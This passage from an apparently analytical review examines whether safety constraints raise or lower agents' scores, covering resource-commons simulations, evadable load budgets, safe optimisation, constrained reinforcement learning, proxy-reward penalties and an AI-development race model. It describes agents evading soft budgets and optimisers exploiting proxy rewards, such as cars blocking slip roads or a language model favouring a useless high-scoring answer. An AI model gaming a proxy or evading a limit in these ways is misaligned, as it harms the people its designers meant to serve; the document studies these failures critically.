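| Six-step planner | 101 | 851 | 20 |
| Stabiliser, threshold 25 | 98 | 848 | −66 |

The stabiliser extracts 16 times, which earns 16 points and reduces the resource to 20 units. It then repeats a six-step cycle of five repairs and one extraction. Each cycle earns 1 point and loses 0.5, so the 164 cycles in the remaining 984 steps add 82 points, for a final score of 98.

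The five-step planner extracts 19 times, repairs once and extracts again. It then has 19.9 points and 1 unit of resource. It would have to repair five times before it could safely extract again, so the next gain is six steps away. Repairing only loses points over the five steps it considers, so it waits for the rest of the run. The six-step planner takes that gain into account. It completes 163 more cycles and finishes with about 101 points, slightly more than the stabiliser.

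One extra step of planning therefore reverses the ranking. In this world, a planner must look at least $d/r + 1$ steps ahead to find repair worthwhile. If each repair restored 5 units instead of 1, two steps would be enough. In the original example, an agent that planned to the end of the run but valued each step 15% less than the one before would also keep repairing. AnankeLabs nevertheless describes its five-step planner as an upper bound on standard planning capabilities. That planner may also have lost for other reasons, such as how it handled noise, but this can't be checked without the parameter values.

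The stabiliser doesn't plan, so whoever sets its threshold needs to know in advance how much damage an extraction does. With a threshold of 6, the stabiliser would make exactly the same moves as the six-step planner. With a threshold of 5, it would extract when exactly 5 units were left and destroy the resource at step 20. A threshold of 25 leaves room for error but lowers the score by about 3 points in this example.

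So the rule supplied foresight that the baselines were not given. This result is consistent with the inequality in the previous section. The column with the higher repair cost also shows the disadvantage of a fixed rule. The six-step planner repairs only when the benefit exceeds the cost, whereas the stabiliser keeps repairing at a loss until the run ends.

A maximiser can arrive at the stabiliser's threshold rule by itself when harvesting could wipe out the population. *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* (2026) considers strategies that extract only when a randomly fluctuating population is above some level. It gives conditions under which the best level is zero, meaning that the harvester should always extract at the maximum rate. One condition is that the population can't reach zero in finite time even under maximal extraction. If it could, extracting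 all the time would have a long-run payoff of zero.

### What the percentages and the growing gap mean

AnankeLabs reports that the stabiliser's lead grew about tenfold when the run length rose from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. In the example, the stabiliser's lead over the pure extractor grows by nearly the same factor, from 78 points to 828, because the stabiliser gains points steadily while the extractor's total is fixed at 20. This growth is linear, as AnankeLabs itself says, although the company also calls the lead an advantage that "compounds over time". A steady loss grows in the same way. When repair deducts 0.3 points, the stabiliser trails the extractor by 86 points after 1,000 steps and by 836 after 10,000, so a longer run helps the rule only where the rule is already an advantage.

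The share of cells that the stabiliser wins depends on which cells the experimenter tests. In the example, the stabiliser beats the pure extractor over 1,000 steps if a repair costs less than about 0.195 points. An experimenter who tested evenly spaced repair costs from 0 to 0.33 would report that the stabiliser wins in 59% of cells. A range of 0 to 1 would give about 20%, and a range of 0 to 0.19 would give 100%. AnankeLabs' figures of 59% to 100% therefore don't measure how often such a rule would help outside the simulation.

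AnankeLabs also stresses the stabiliser's robustness to noise. Its mean advantage changed by less than 1% when the company varied the noise in damage eightfold and the noise in benefit tenfold. But if the noise averages out to zero, an extraction still earns and destroys the same amount on average, and mean income depends mainly on those averages. The noise would matter if it sometimes reduced the resource from the threshold to zero. In the example, a threshold of 25 leaves enough for about five average extractions, so this would rarely happen unless the noise were large.

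A more important assumption is that a crash is permanent. According to *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025), much of the literature on tipping points in renewable resources assumes the same, but the paper models a resource that can recover. Recovery could easily change which agent wins in the example. The pure extractor earns 20 points in 20 steps, while the stabiliser takes about 240 steps to earn the same amount once it has settled into its cycle. If the resource returned to 100 units within about 220 steps of each crash, the extractor would earn more over a long run by destroying it repeatedly.

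### When agents share the resource

A stabiliser that has a resource to itself gets all the benefit of its repairs. In *The Commons Test*, AnankeLabs put between 2 and 16 agents on one resource and varied the proportion of stabilisers from 0% to 100%. The rest were maximisers, which always extracted. All the agents moved at the same time, and none could observe the others' strategies, actions or scores. AnankeLabs ran 180,320 simulations.

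AnankeLabs reports that groups with less than half stabilisers always collapsed, including all 32,000 noisy runs with 25% stabilisers, and that groups above that level nearly always survived. It calls this a phase transition at 50%. A simpler explanation is that repair has to keep up with damage. Let $s$ be the fraction of stabilisers. When the resource is low, every stabiliser repairs and every maximiser extracts, so the group survives in the long run only if

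$$s r \ge (1-s)d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \ge \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

The threshold is 50% stabilisers when a repair restores exactly what an extraction destroys. In the single-agent example, an extraction destroys five times what a repair restores, so a group with those numbers would need at least 83% stabilisers. If a repair restored four times what an extraction destroyed, 20% would be enough. The 50% figure therefore depends on the relative sizes of repairs and extractions, and it may not be precise. Below 50%, AnankeLabs gives a separate result only for groups with 25% stabilisers. If it tested no mixture in between, its findings would fit any simulation in which a repair restores between one and three times what an extraction destroys.

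Larger groups did worse and needed a larger safety margin, at least 50 units for groups of eight compared with 25 for groups of four. AnankeLabs concludes that larger organisations need stronger safeguards. Group size does not appear in the formula, because doubling it doubles both damage and repair, but a larger group can destroy more in a single step. If an extraction does 5 units of damage, eight agents can remove 40 units at once. With a threshold of 25, they might all extract when 30 units were left and use up the resource before any of them started to repair it.

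In every mixed group that survived, the maximisers scored 1,000 points, the highest score possible. In groups with half stabilisers, the stabilisers averaged −355. An agent that waited for the entire run would have scored zero, so a stabiliser would have scored higher by waiting and letting the resource collapse. These groups averaged about 322 points per agent. A group made up entirely of stabilisers would have averaged about the same, because the resource supports the same mix of extraction and repair no matter who does which, but each agent would have received an equal share. The rule that protected a lone agent mostly protects the other agents in a mixed group, as the catch limit did for the skipper who shared her stock with nine other boats.

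Whether restraint is needed also depends on whether the resource grows back. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) models a shared fishery in which harvesting at full effort is the equilibrium for short-sighted agents, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its effort alone. The agents can fish at full effort forever without wiping out the stock if its natural size is large enough for their number, but if it is small enough, a single step at full effort leaves no fish. Even when the stock is safe, the agents have a reason to hold back, because a larger stock gives larger catches.

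### Taxes, turns and subsidies

AnankeLabs then tested three policies on groups that had always collapsed. The first taxed extraction at 10% and spent the revenue on repairing the resource, at 50% efficiency. The second, rotation, allowed only a quarter of the agents to extract at each step. The third, a subsidy, added points to the score of any agent that repaired the resource. The tax and the rotation each raised survival from 0% to 100%, and the subsidy had no effect.

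Judging by the published scores, the groups saved by the tax and by rotation appear to have been close to surviving anyway. A maximiser that extracts on all 1,000 steps and pays a tenth in tax keeps 900 points. AnankeLabs reports an average of 338 points per agent under the tax and a gap of 1,124 points between maximisers and stabilisers, so the stabilisers must have scored −224 and made up exactly half of the group. Under rotation, a maximiser that gets its turn on a quarter of the steps earns 250 points. Given the reported gap of 290 and average of 105, the stabilisers must have scored −40 and again made up half of the group.

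So the tax appears to have saved groups that were already at the 50% threshold, where a little extra repair may be enough. Without the tax, these groups may have collapsed because their safety margin was too small or because of noise. A group with only a quarter stabilisers would need much more extra repair. If one repair restores as much as one extraction destroys, the tax revenue from each extraction would have to undo two thirds of its damage. AnankeLabs does not say how many units of resource a taxed point buys, so we cannot know whether a 10% tax could do that.

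AnankeLabs calls the contrast between the tax and the subsidy its sharpest finding, and infers that only policies that act on the physical resource work near collapse. But no subsidy of any size could have worked in this simulation, because the agents ignore their scores when they choose. A stabiliser responds only to the level of the resource, and a maximiser always extracts, so paying agents to repair cannot make any of them repair more. For the same reason, a tax would have failed even at a rate of 99% if its revenue had not been used to restore the resource.

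An agent that optimises would react to such a payment. *Regulation of renewable resource exploitation* (2019) models a harvester that plans its harvest around a tax due at the end of the period. If the harvester cannot renew the resource, it cuts its harvest in advance to reduce the tax. If it can, it harvests more for most of the period and restores the stock towards the end. The tax affects the stock only by changing the harvester's behaviour, and a harvester that can renew the resource satisfies the regulator while taking more. AnankeLabs' agents follow fixed rules and cannot adjust in either way, so the experiment provides little evidence about how real firms, or AI systems that adapt to incentives, would respond to a subsidy.

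In a further study, modelled on Axelrod's tournament, AnankeLabs ran 15 strategies through 291,600 simulated tournaments. It reports that Pavlov, which repeats a move that worked and switches after one that failed, dominated in 99.6% of runs where cooperating put the individual at a disadvantage but still helped the group.

### Budgets that agents can evade

AnankeLabs' stabilisers always obey their rule. In *The Viable Corridor*, Frank Peterlein, an independent researcher in Berlin, asks what happens when agents can get around a limit. He describes the work as a draft that is not yet ready for submission. It includes a simulation in which 40 agents compete for shares of a fixed total and put a load on a common resource as they do so.

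Each agent has a fixed level of capability. At every step, agents that are more capable than the average gain share from the others, with some random noise. The group's total load on the resource is

$$m = \eta \sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the capability of agent $i$, $w_i$ is its share, and $\eta$ converts activity into load. The resource can absorb a load of $D$ per step without harm. Anything above that adds to a running total of damage, which never goes down, and the resource collapses when the total reaches a set limit.

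A budget is supposed to keep the load at or below $D$. Under a hard budget, the simulation cuts the load to $D$ whenever the agents exceed it, as a hardware limit might. Under a soft budget, the agents evade the limit and a fraction $e$ of the excess gets through. If $e = 1$, the budget does not reduce the load. A separate mechanism, which Peterlein calls regulation, takes some share from any agent that has grown too large and spreads it evenly over the whole group. A run fails if the resource collapses or if one agent's share reaches the level that counts as a monopoly.

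Peterlein ran each condition 200 times. With the hard budget, the resource almost never collapsed, however capable the agents were. With the soft budget, the share of runs ending in collapse rose from almost none to all as capability rose past the point where the group's average load exceeded $D$. Among highly capable agents, a hard budget with weak regulation prevented collapse but still led to a monopoly in about 26% of runs. With strong regulation but a soft budget, every run ended in collapse. Only a hard budget combined with adequate regulation kept the rates of both collapse and monopoly close to zero.

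The first of these results is true by definition. *Agent-Ecology Stress Test*, the notes that accompany the code, states that overshoot can never accumulate under a hard budget. If damage consists only of load above $D$, and the simulation never lets load exceed $D$, there can be no damage. The simulation does not test whether anyone could build a budget that capable agents cannot evade, which would be the difficult part in practice.

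The model is more informative about partial evasion. Damage grows by $e(m-D)$ per step, so a leaky budget only postpones the collapse. As a made-up example, suppose the resource can absorb $D = 100$ units per step, the agents produce $m = 110$, and the resource collapses once the excess adds up to 1,000. With a purely advisory budget ($e = 1$), it collapses after 100 steps. If only a tenth of the excess gets through ($e = 0.1$), it lasts 1,000 steps. A tester who stopped after 500 steps would wrongly conclude that the second budget prevented collapse.

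The collapse also depends on the assumption that agents produce the same load however degraded the resource is. Peterlein's draft contains a second model, which uses equations instead of simulating individual agents, and an early version of it did not make this assumption. In that version, damage to the resource slowed the agents down, which reduced their load. In a stress test, accumulated damage then levelled off at 86% of the fatal amount, and the resource survived. Peterlein rewrote the equations so that damage no longer reduced the load, and in the same test the damage reached 27 times the fatal amount. He records the change and argues that the earlier version describes a system that backs off near its limits, while the later one describes an optimiser that does not. The simulation with 40 agents also assumes that damage does not reduce the load.

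Peterlein presents the two models as structurally independent, and in each model highly capable agents need both kinds of restriction. In the equations, stronger regulation alone left the load too high, while a resource that could absorb more load still allowed one agent to take about 62% of the total, above the 45% failure threshold. But one person designed both models, and they use the same kind of regulation and the same rule for accumulating damage. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than a replication by someone else would be. The draft has had some review, but the sections with its predictions about AI had not been reviewed in the current version, and Peterlein says that the agent simulation is not a test on real AI agents.

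His simulation also measures only how often runs fail. A hard budget cuts activity whenever the agents exceed it, but the simulation doesn't count the value of the lost activity. The results are therefore evidence about survival but not about whether the constrained group would earn more in total.

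## Experiments with learning algorithms

Unlike the fixed-rule agents in the resource simulations, a learning agent has to learn which actions earn points and which are dangerous. A safety constraint can raise its score by preventing an accident that would end the run, or lower it by preventing a trial that would have gone well.

### Searching when a bad trial can end the search

Kim and colleagues tested six optimisers on finding the highest point of a noisy mathematical function. A trial was unsafe if its value fell below a threshold. Each optimiser started from 2 or 10 safe points and could make 100 trials. Two were the evolutionary algorithms mentioned earlier. One ignored the threshold, and the other discarded any new candidate whose nearest tested neighbour had been unsafe. The other four optimisers used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the value of an untested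 point and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. These four tried only points that they classed as safe.

The two evolutionary algorithms differ only in the filter, so comparing them is the best test of the constraint. When unsafe trials had no consequences, the filter made little difference. On a function with a single peak, both versions found similarly good solutions, and the filtered one made the same number of unsafe trials or slightly fewer. On a function with four peaks, when three quarters of the space was unsafe, both versions found better solutions than the Gaussian-process methods but made more unsafe trials than most of those methods.

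Kim and colleagues then stopped each run at its first unsafe trial. On the four-peaked function, the filtered algorithm now did far worse, because it usually made an unsafe trial early on, and two of the Gaussian-process methods did best. On the single peak, only the other two Gaussian-process methods climbed efficiently to the top. These two also used a figure for the function's maximum slope. On the four-peaked function, that figure came from the edges of the space, where the slopes are much steeper than near the peaks, so the two methods treated almost every new point as too risky and barely improved on their starting points.

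The filter did not raise score or safety by much. When accidents were fatal, how much caution helped depended on how well the optimiser could predict danger. The test also favoured safety constraints, because unsafe trials were low-scoring by definition.

### How much aversion to ruin pays

Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, returned to the survival bandit, in which play stops when the budget runs out, and varied how strongly the agent avoids ruin. Their agent tries to maximise

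$$\mathbb{E}[b_T - b_0] - \lambda \, \mathbb{P}(\text{ruin}),$$

where $b_0$ is the starting budget, $b_T$ is the final budget and $\lambda$ is the number of points that ruin subtracts. To value an arm, the agent resamples the rewards it has already had from that arm into 100 imaginary futures and averages the results.

Veroutis and Godin ran each policy 1,000 times, with eight arms, 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5. The table compares ordinary UCB with the new policy at five levels of aversion. Ruined runs count as having a budget of zero. The last column shows the average budget among surviving runs, calculated by dividing the overall average by the survival rate.

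| Policy | Runs survived | Average final budget | Average among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 | 4.1 |
| λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 | 4.3 |
| λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 | 3.8 |
| λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 | 2.5 |
| λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 | 2.3 |

Up to λ = 100, more aversion to ruin raised both the survival rate and the average budget. Cautious survivors ended with less money than bold ones, but there were about twice as many of them. Between λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, the average budget fell slightly and survival rose by one percentage point. Veroutis and Godin describe this as a trade-off between reward and ruin, although a one-point difference over 1,000 runs could easily be due to chance.

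With λ = 0, the agent's objective is its expected budget, so a perfect optimiser would have achieved the highest expected budget with no penalty. The agent with λ = 100 ended up richer, which suggests that the agent with λ = 0 misjudged its options. It had little data early in the run, and it valued each arm as if it would play that arm until the end. The penalty seems to have compensated for these errors.

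UCB's poor result is weaker evidence for caution than it looks. UCB adds an exploration bonus to each arm's average reward, and Veroutis and Godin set the bonus very high. After 500 rounds spread evenly over eight arms, the bonus is about 1 point, while the arms' true averages differ by at most 0.02. UCB was therefore choosing among the arms almost evenly even when the run ended. The new policies add the same bonus to an estimate of the total reward over all remaining rounds, so it affects their choices much less. Raising λ reduces its influence further, so some of the apparent benefit of aversion to ruin may come from exploring less.

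Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023), in *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, found that an algorithm not designed to avoid ruin could also survive well. They tuned a variant of UCB on an ordinary two-armed bandit, where the agent cannot go broke, and the best settings put more weight on known rewards and less on exploration. They then ran it on survival bandits with 8, 32 and 128 arms. One arm won a point 55% of the time and lost a point otherwise, while every other arm won 45% of the time. The agent started with 10 points per arm and played for up to 50,000 rounds.

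In all three cases, the variant had the highest survival rate and the largest average budget, ahead of Thompson sampling and three other versions of UCB. None of these algorithms took its remaining budget into account, so better search reduced ruin without a safety constraint. Manome and colleagues did not test a ruin-averse algorithm, which might have done better.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit on accidents

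Most constrained reinforcement learning uses the hard limit described earlier, which keeps the expected cost $J_c$ at or below $d$. A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a fine that changes during training:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\theta) - \lambda \, \big(J_c(\theta) - d\big).$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers that define the agent's policy. The agent changes $\theta$ to increase the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The training program raises $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, but never to less than zero.

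For the skipper, this would be a fine per tonne of cod that the ministry raises after each season she exceeds her quota and lowers after each season she stays under it. Unlike a fixed fine, it moves toward the level at which she just meets the quota. But it rises only after she has overfished, so this method does not prevent accidents while the agent is learning.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards like fragile vases and moving objects. The robot is a simple point-like one, a car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. The limit was 25 steps with an unsafe contact per episode of 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each of 18 environments.

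The baseline was unconstrained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint, PPO earned 24% of the baseline's reward and eliminated about 97% of the cost above the limit. TRPO, a related algorithm, earned 33% of the baseline's reward with a multiplier and 109% without one. A third method, which calculates a new penalty at each update, earned 78% but left 59% of the excess cost in place. The loss of reward grew with the number of hazards. PPO with a multiplier kept 35% of the baseline's reward on the easier courses and 13% on the more crowded ones.

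The constraint therefore made the robots safer but lowered their measured score. As in the gridworld with the box, a longer run would not make up for the lost reward, because accidents in Safety Gym don't end the episode. The hazard zones, for example, are circles on the floor with no physical effect.

It is less clear how much of the loss was unavoidable. Ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk, while PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no reward with the same robot. A robot that never learns to reach its goal has few accidents, but a better algorithm might find a way to reach the goal safely. Ray and colleagues warn that their hand-tuned settings do not show each method's best performance. The results are also from 2019, and researchers have since built other benchmarks, such as *CRAX* (2026), which is meant to speed up this kind of testing.

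Ray and colleagues also propose ranking any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. A robot that stands still and meets the limit would then beat a robot that breaks it but earns four times as much reward as its constrained rivals. Whether a constrained algorithm "outperformed" an unconstrained one can therefore depend on whether the ranking used such a rule.

Ray and colleagues argue that costs may be easier to reuse than rewards. A reward for assembling widgets is little help with another task, but "do not strike a human" applies to almost any task a robot might have. This is their reply to the common objection that constraints only replace the problem of specifying the right reward with the problem of specifying the right costs.

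### When an accident ends the attempt

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) studied tasks in which violating a safety constraint ends the attempt, so the agent loses both its chance of success and the experience it would have gained afterwards. Their agent has two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward. A safety critic estimates the probability that each action the task policy proposes will lead to a violation. If the estimate is too high, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce that probability, chooses the action instead.

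Thananjeyan and colleagues compared this agent with an unconstrained one and with five earlier safety methods in six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. They also ran a smaller comparison on a real surgical robot. They scored each method by dividing its successes plus 1 by its violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best earlier method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot.

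That ratio can rise without more successes. An agent with 99 successes and 99 violations scores 1, while one with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10. In many cases, the earlier methods completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but had more violations. In the block-lifting task, however, the best version of Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations, so the restriction raised the measured score as well as safety.

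Information again had a large effect. Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the safety critic recorded violations. They used 20,000 steps of recordings in the block-lifting task, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Without this preparation, Recovery RL performed much worse. The earlier methods that used a safety critic had the same recordings, so the recordings alone can't explain Recovery RL's lead over them. The unconstrained agent did not have them, and part of its disadvantage was that it had to discover every danger by encountering it.

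An agent can also forget a danger after learning to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how this happens in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action. Such an agent typically trains on a store of recent experience, so once it avoids accidents, examples of them gradually disappear from the store. The network's estimates for dangerous states then drift, and the agent may return to those states. Adding a large negative reward for accidents does not solve this, because the agent forgets the reward along with the accident.

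Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, and a permanent store of the states that came shortly before each accident. The fear model estimates the probability that an accident is near, and the training procedure subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of that probability from the value of entering a state. They report that the agent learned to avoid accidents indefinitely in toy problems. In Atari games, where they counted every lost life as an accident, the penalty raised the agent's score in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. The score improved most in Freeway, and the agent also had fewer accidents in Asteroids.

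Their theorem shows when such a penalty causes little loss of reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy enters danger states with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Its average penalty is then at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The best policy under the penalty must do at least as well once its own penalty is subtracted, so its loss of average reward can't exceed $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005. If the best policy spent 40% of its time in danger states, the bound would be 0.2, so the penalty could substantially reduce reward in a task where good play requires constant risk.

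In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) also use fear, but try to remove the need for accidents. They give the agent a few example sequences of dangerous behaviour, and a memory network lowers its reward when its recent observations resemble them. They tested the agent in Miniworld Sidewalk, a simulated environment where death ends the attempt but carries no penalty from which the agent could learn. They report that it learned to avoid death and solved the task. Changing the threshold at which fear sets in produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. The result supports the earlier finding that avoiding fatal errors can help an agent complete its task, but here too the constrained agent received information about danger that an ordinary learner would lack.

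### When the score leaves something out

The studies so far mostly test whether a constraint raises the agent's own score. But a constraint can also lower a proxy score while improving the outcome the designer wants, as the rule about the box did. Suppose a fishing crew works 100 hours a week and spends $x$ of them fishing and the rest on safety checks. The harbour values the catch at $\sqrt{x}$ and the crew's safety at $\sqrt{100-x}$, so each extra hour on either brings a smaller gain. But the harbour measures and rewards only the catch.

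If the crew starts with 20 hours of fishing, the harbour's true outcome is about 13.4. Increasing fishing to $x = 50$ hours raises both the measured score and the true outcome, which peaks at 14.1, so anyone who looked only at this range would think the score was a perfect proxy. Beyond 50 hours, the true outcome falls, reaching 10 when the crew skips every check. A cap of 50 hours therefore lowers the highest measured score from 10 to 7.1 but raises the true outcome from 10 to 14.1.

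The harbour could set the best cap only if it knew how much safety is worth, and then it could have put safety in the score instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a restriction that requires less knowledge. The agent optimises the proxy but pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour. They reason that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary situations, and that the correlation is likely to break in unfamiliar ones.

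In one task, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designers want short journeys and use average speed as the proxy. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds are associated with shorter journeys. A system that optimises speed without restriction learns to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars trying to join it wait indefinitely.

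Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, $R$ the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under $\pi_0$. The symbols $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under $\pi_0$. Then for any policy $\pi$ that stays within situations and actions that can occur under $\pi_0$,

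$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations and actions that $\pi$ produces differ from those under $\pi_0$. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same gain requires the policy to move further from $\pi_0$, so that $\chi^2 = 9$, the bound becomes negative and no longer guarantees any improvement.

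The experiments compared several penalties in five tasks, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. The KL penalty, the usual one for language models, limits how much the agent's choice of action differs from the reference policy's in each situation. The χ² penalty also covers the situations that the agent's actions lead to. This distinction makes no difference in the language-model task.

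| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
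| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the proxy without a penalty gave a worse true outcome than not optimising at all, and optimising with the χ² penalty gave a better one than either. The penalty improved the true outcome even though it can't raise the highest achievable proxy score.

The KL penalty did not help with insulin. The proxy for that task gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less than the reference dose at each step. These reductions are too small for a limit on individual actions to catch, but they add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A limit on the resulting situations does catch the problem.

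Staying close to the reference policy also rules out much better policies. Training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in pandemic control. In the tomato task, the agent trained on the proxy did better than the one trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the true reward must have missed its best policy, and the reference policy may have guided the proxy-trained agent's search.

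Two features of the experiments make the penalties look more reliable than they would be in practice. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not identify that strength. In the language-model task, the "true" reward was also a proxy, a larger and more robust model of human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

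A KL penalty can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (extremely large errors are rare, but not rare enough to ignore). Suppose a language model gives a useless answer once in a trillion replies, and the proxy scores it at a million points, while ordinary answers differ by about 1 point. If the model always gives that answer, its average score rises by about a million, but the KL divergence from its original behaviour is only about 28. Unless the penalty exceeds roughly 36,000 points per unit of divergence, the policy with the highest penalised score gives the useless answer most of the time. A penalty that large would also prevent the model from learning from ordinary differences in quality.

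The χ² penalty grows much faster than the KL divergence as the model moves toward rare answers. If the model gave the useless answer in 1% of replies, its average score would rise by 10,000 points. The KL divergence would be only 0.22, but the square root of χ², which the theorem uses, would also be about 10,000. The theorem still requires the proxy's scores to have finite variance under the reference policy. If the errors are so heavy-tailed that this variance is infinite, the correlation $r$ is undefined and the guarantee does not apply.

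## Models of races and evolutionary selection

Agents in evolutionary models copy one another, unlike the learning agents in the previous experiments, and a strategy performs well if it spreads. A cautious strategy can disappear even though everyone would score higher if they all used it, because agents copy whoever is ahead of them.

### A race in which precautions cost time

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to companies racing to build a dominant AI system. The race consists of $W$ rounds of work. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost $c$, or skips them and works $s$ times as fast. Two rivals share a benefit $b$ per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize $B$, which they split if they tie.

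A developer that always skips precautions has a probability $p_r$ of suffering a disaster, which wipes out everything it has earned. Skipping them half the time halves this risk. A regulator also catches an unsafe developer with probability $p_{fo}$ in each round, and the developer earns nothing for that round. Only the developer that skips precautions suffers the disaster, so a rule requiring them protects the developer that follows it.

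The population has 100 developers, each with one of three strategies. Some always take precautions and some never do. The rest are conditionally safe: they take precautions in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move, as tit for tat does. A developer's score is its average income per round. From time to time, a developer with score $f$ looks at another with score $f'$ and adopts that developer's strategy with probability

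$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f'-f)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in score affect whom developers copy. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Han and colleagues use for most of their results, a developer copies someone who scores 10 points more with probability 73%, and someone who scores 10 points less with probability 27%. Because developers very rarely try a strategy at random, the whole population uses a single strategy most of the time, until a new strategy happens to take over. Han and colleagues calculate what fraction of the time the population uses each strategy.

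### When safety is best and when it spreads

The results depend on the length of the race. In a short race, the prize divided by the number of rounds is far larger than the benefit from one round ($B/W \gg b$), so a player's score depends almost entirely on finishing first. The table shows approximate scores per round for a prize of 10,000 points, a race of 100 rounds and a speed gain of $s = 1.5$. The scores leave out the small benefits and costs of individual rounds.

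| Developer and rival | Disaster risk 20% | Disaster risk 60% | Disaster risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, against safe | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Unsafe, against unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

When the disaster risk is 60%, developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers get 30 points each while two safe ones get 50. In the simulations, unsafe developers took over at this risk level, whereas safe and conditionally safe developers took over at 90%.

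The general conditions follow from the same four payoffs. Developers as a group do better with precautions if two safe developers outscore two unsafe ones:

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad \text{or} \quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Imitation favours precautions if a safe developer outscores an unsafe one when each meets both kinds of rival equally often:

$$\frac{B}{2W} + 0 > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad \text{or} \quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

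With $s = 1.5$, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all teams took precautions, but almost none do. Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that waits one round before responding is already behind. More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams, the lower boundary stays at 33%, but imitation favours precautions only above 94%, since a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

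Han and colleagues conclude that skipping precautions is better for the group when the risk is below 33%, but this depends on measuring income per round. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers can each expect 4,000 points from the prize, whereas two safe ones each get 5,000. The unsafe pair earns more per round only because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. If total income were the measure, precautions would be better for the group at any level of risk, but imitation would still eliminate them unless the risk exceeded 67%.

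The model also assumes that a safe developer gets no prize if its unsafe rival has a disaster. This removes the main advantage of caution, which is outlasting reckless rivals. If a survivor could always finish the race and collect the prize, and disasters struck developers independently, the gap between what is best for the group and what spreads would almost vanish. With $s = 1.5$, precautions would be better for the group above a risk of about 58% and would spread by imitation above about 59%. The severity of the dilemma therefore depends largely on the assumption that the first disaster ends the contest for everyone.

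### Races with no finish in sight

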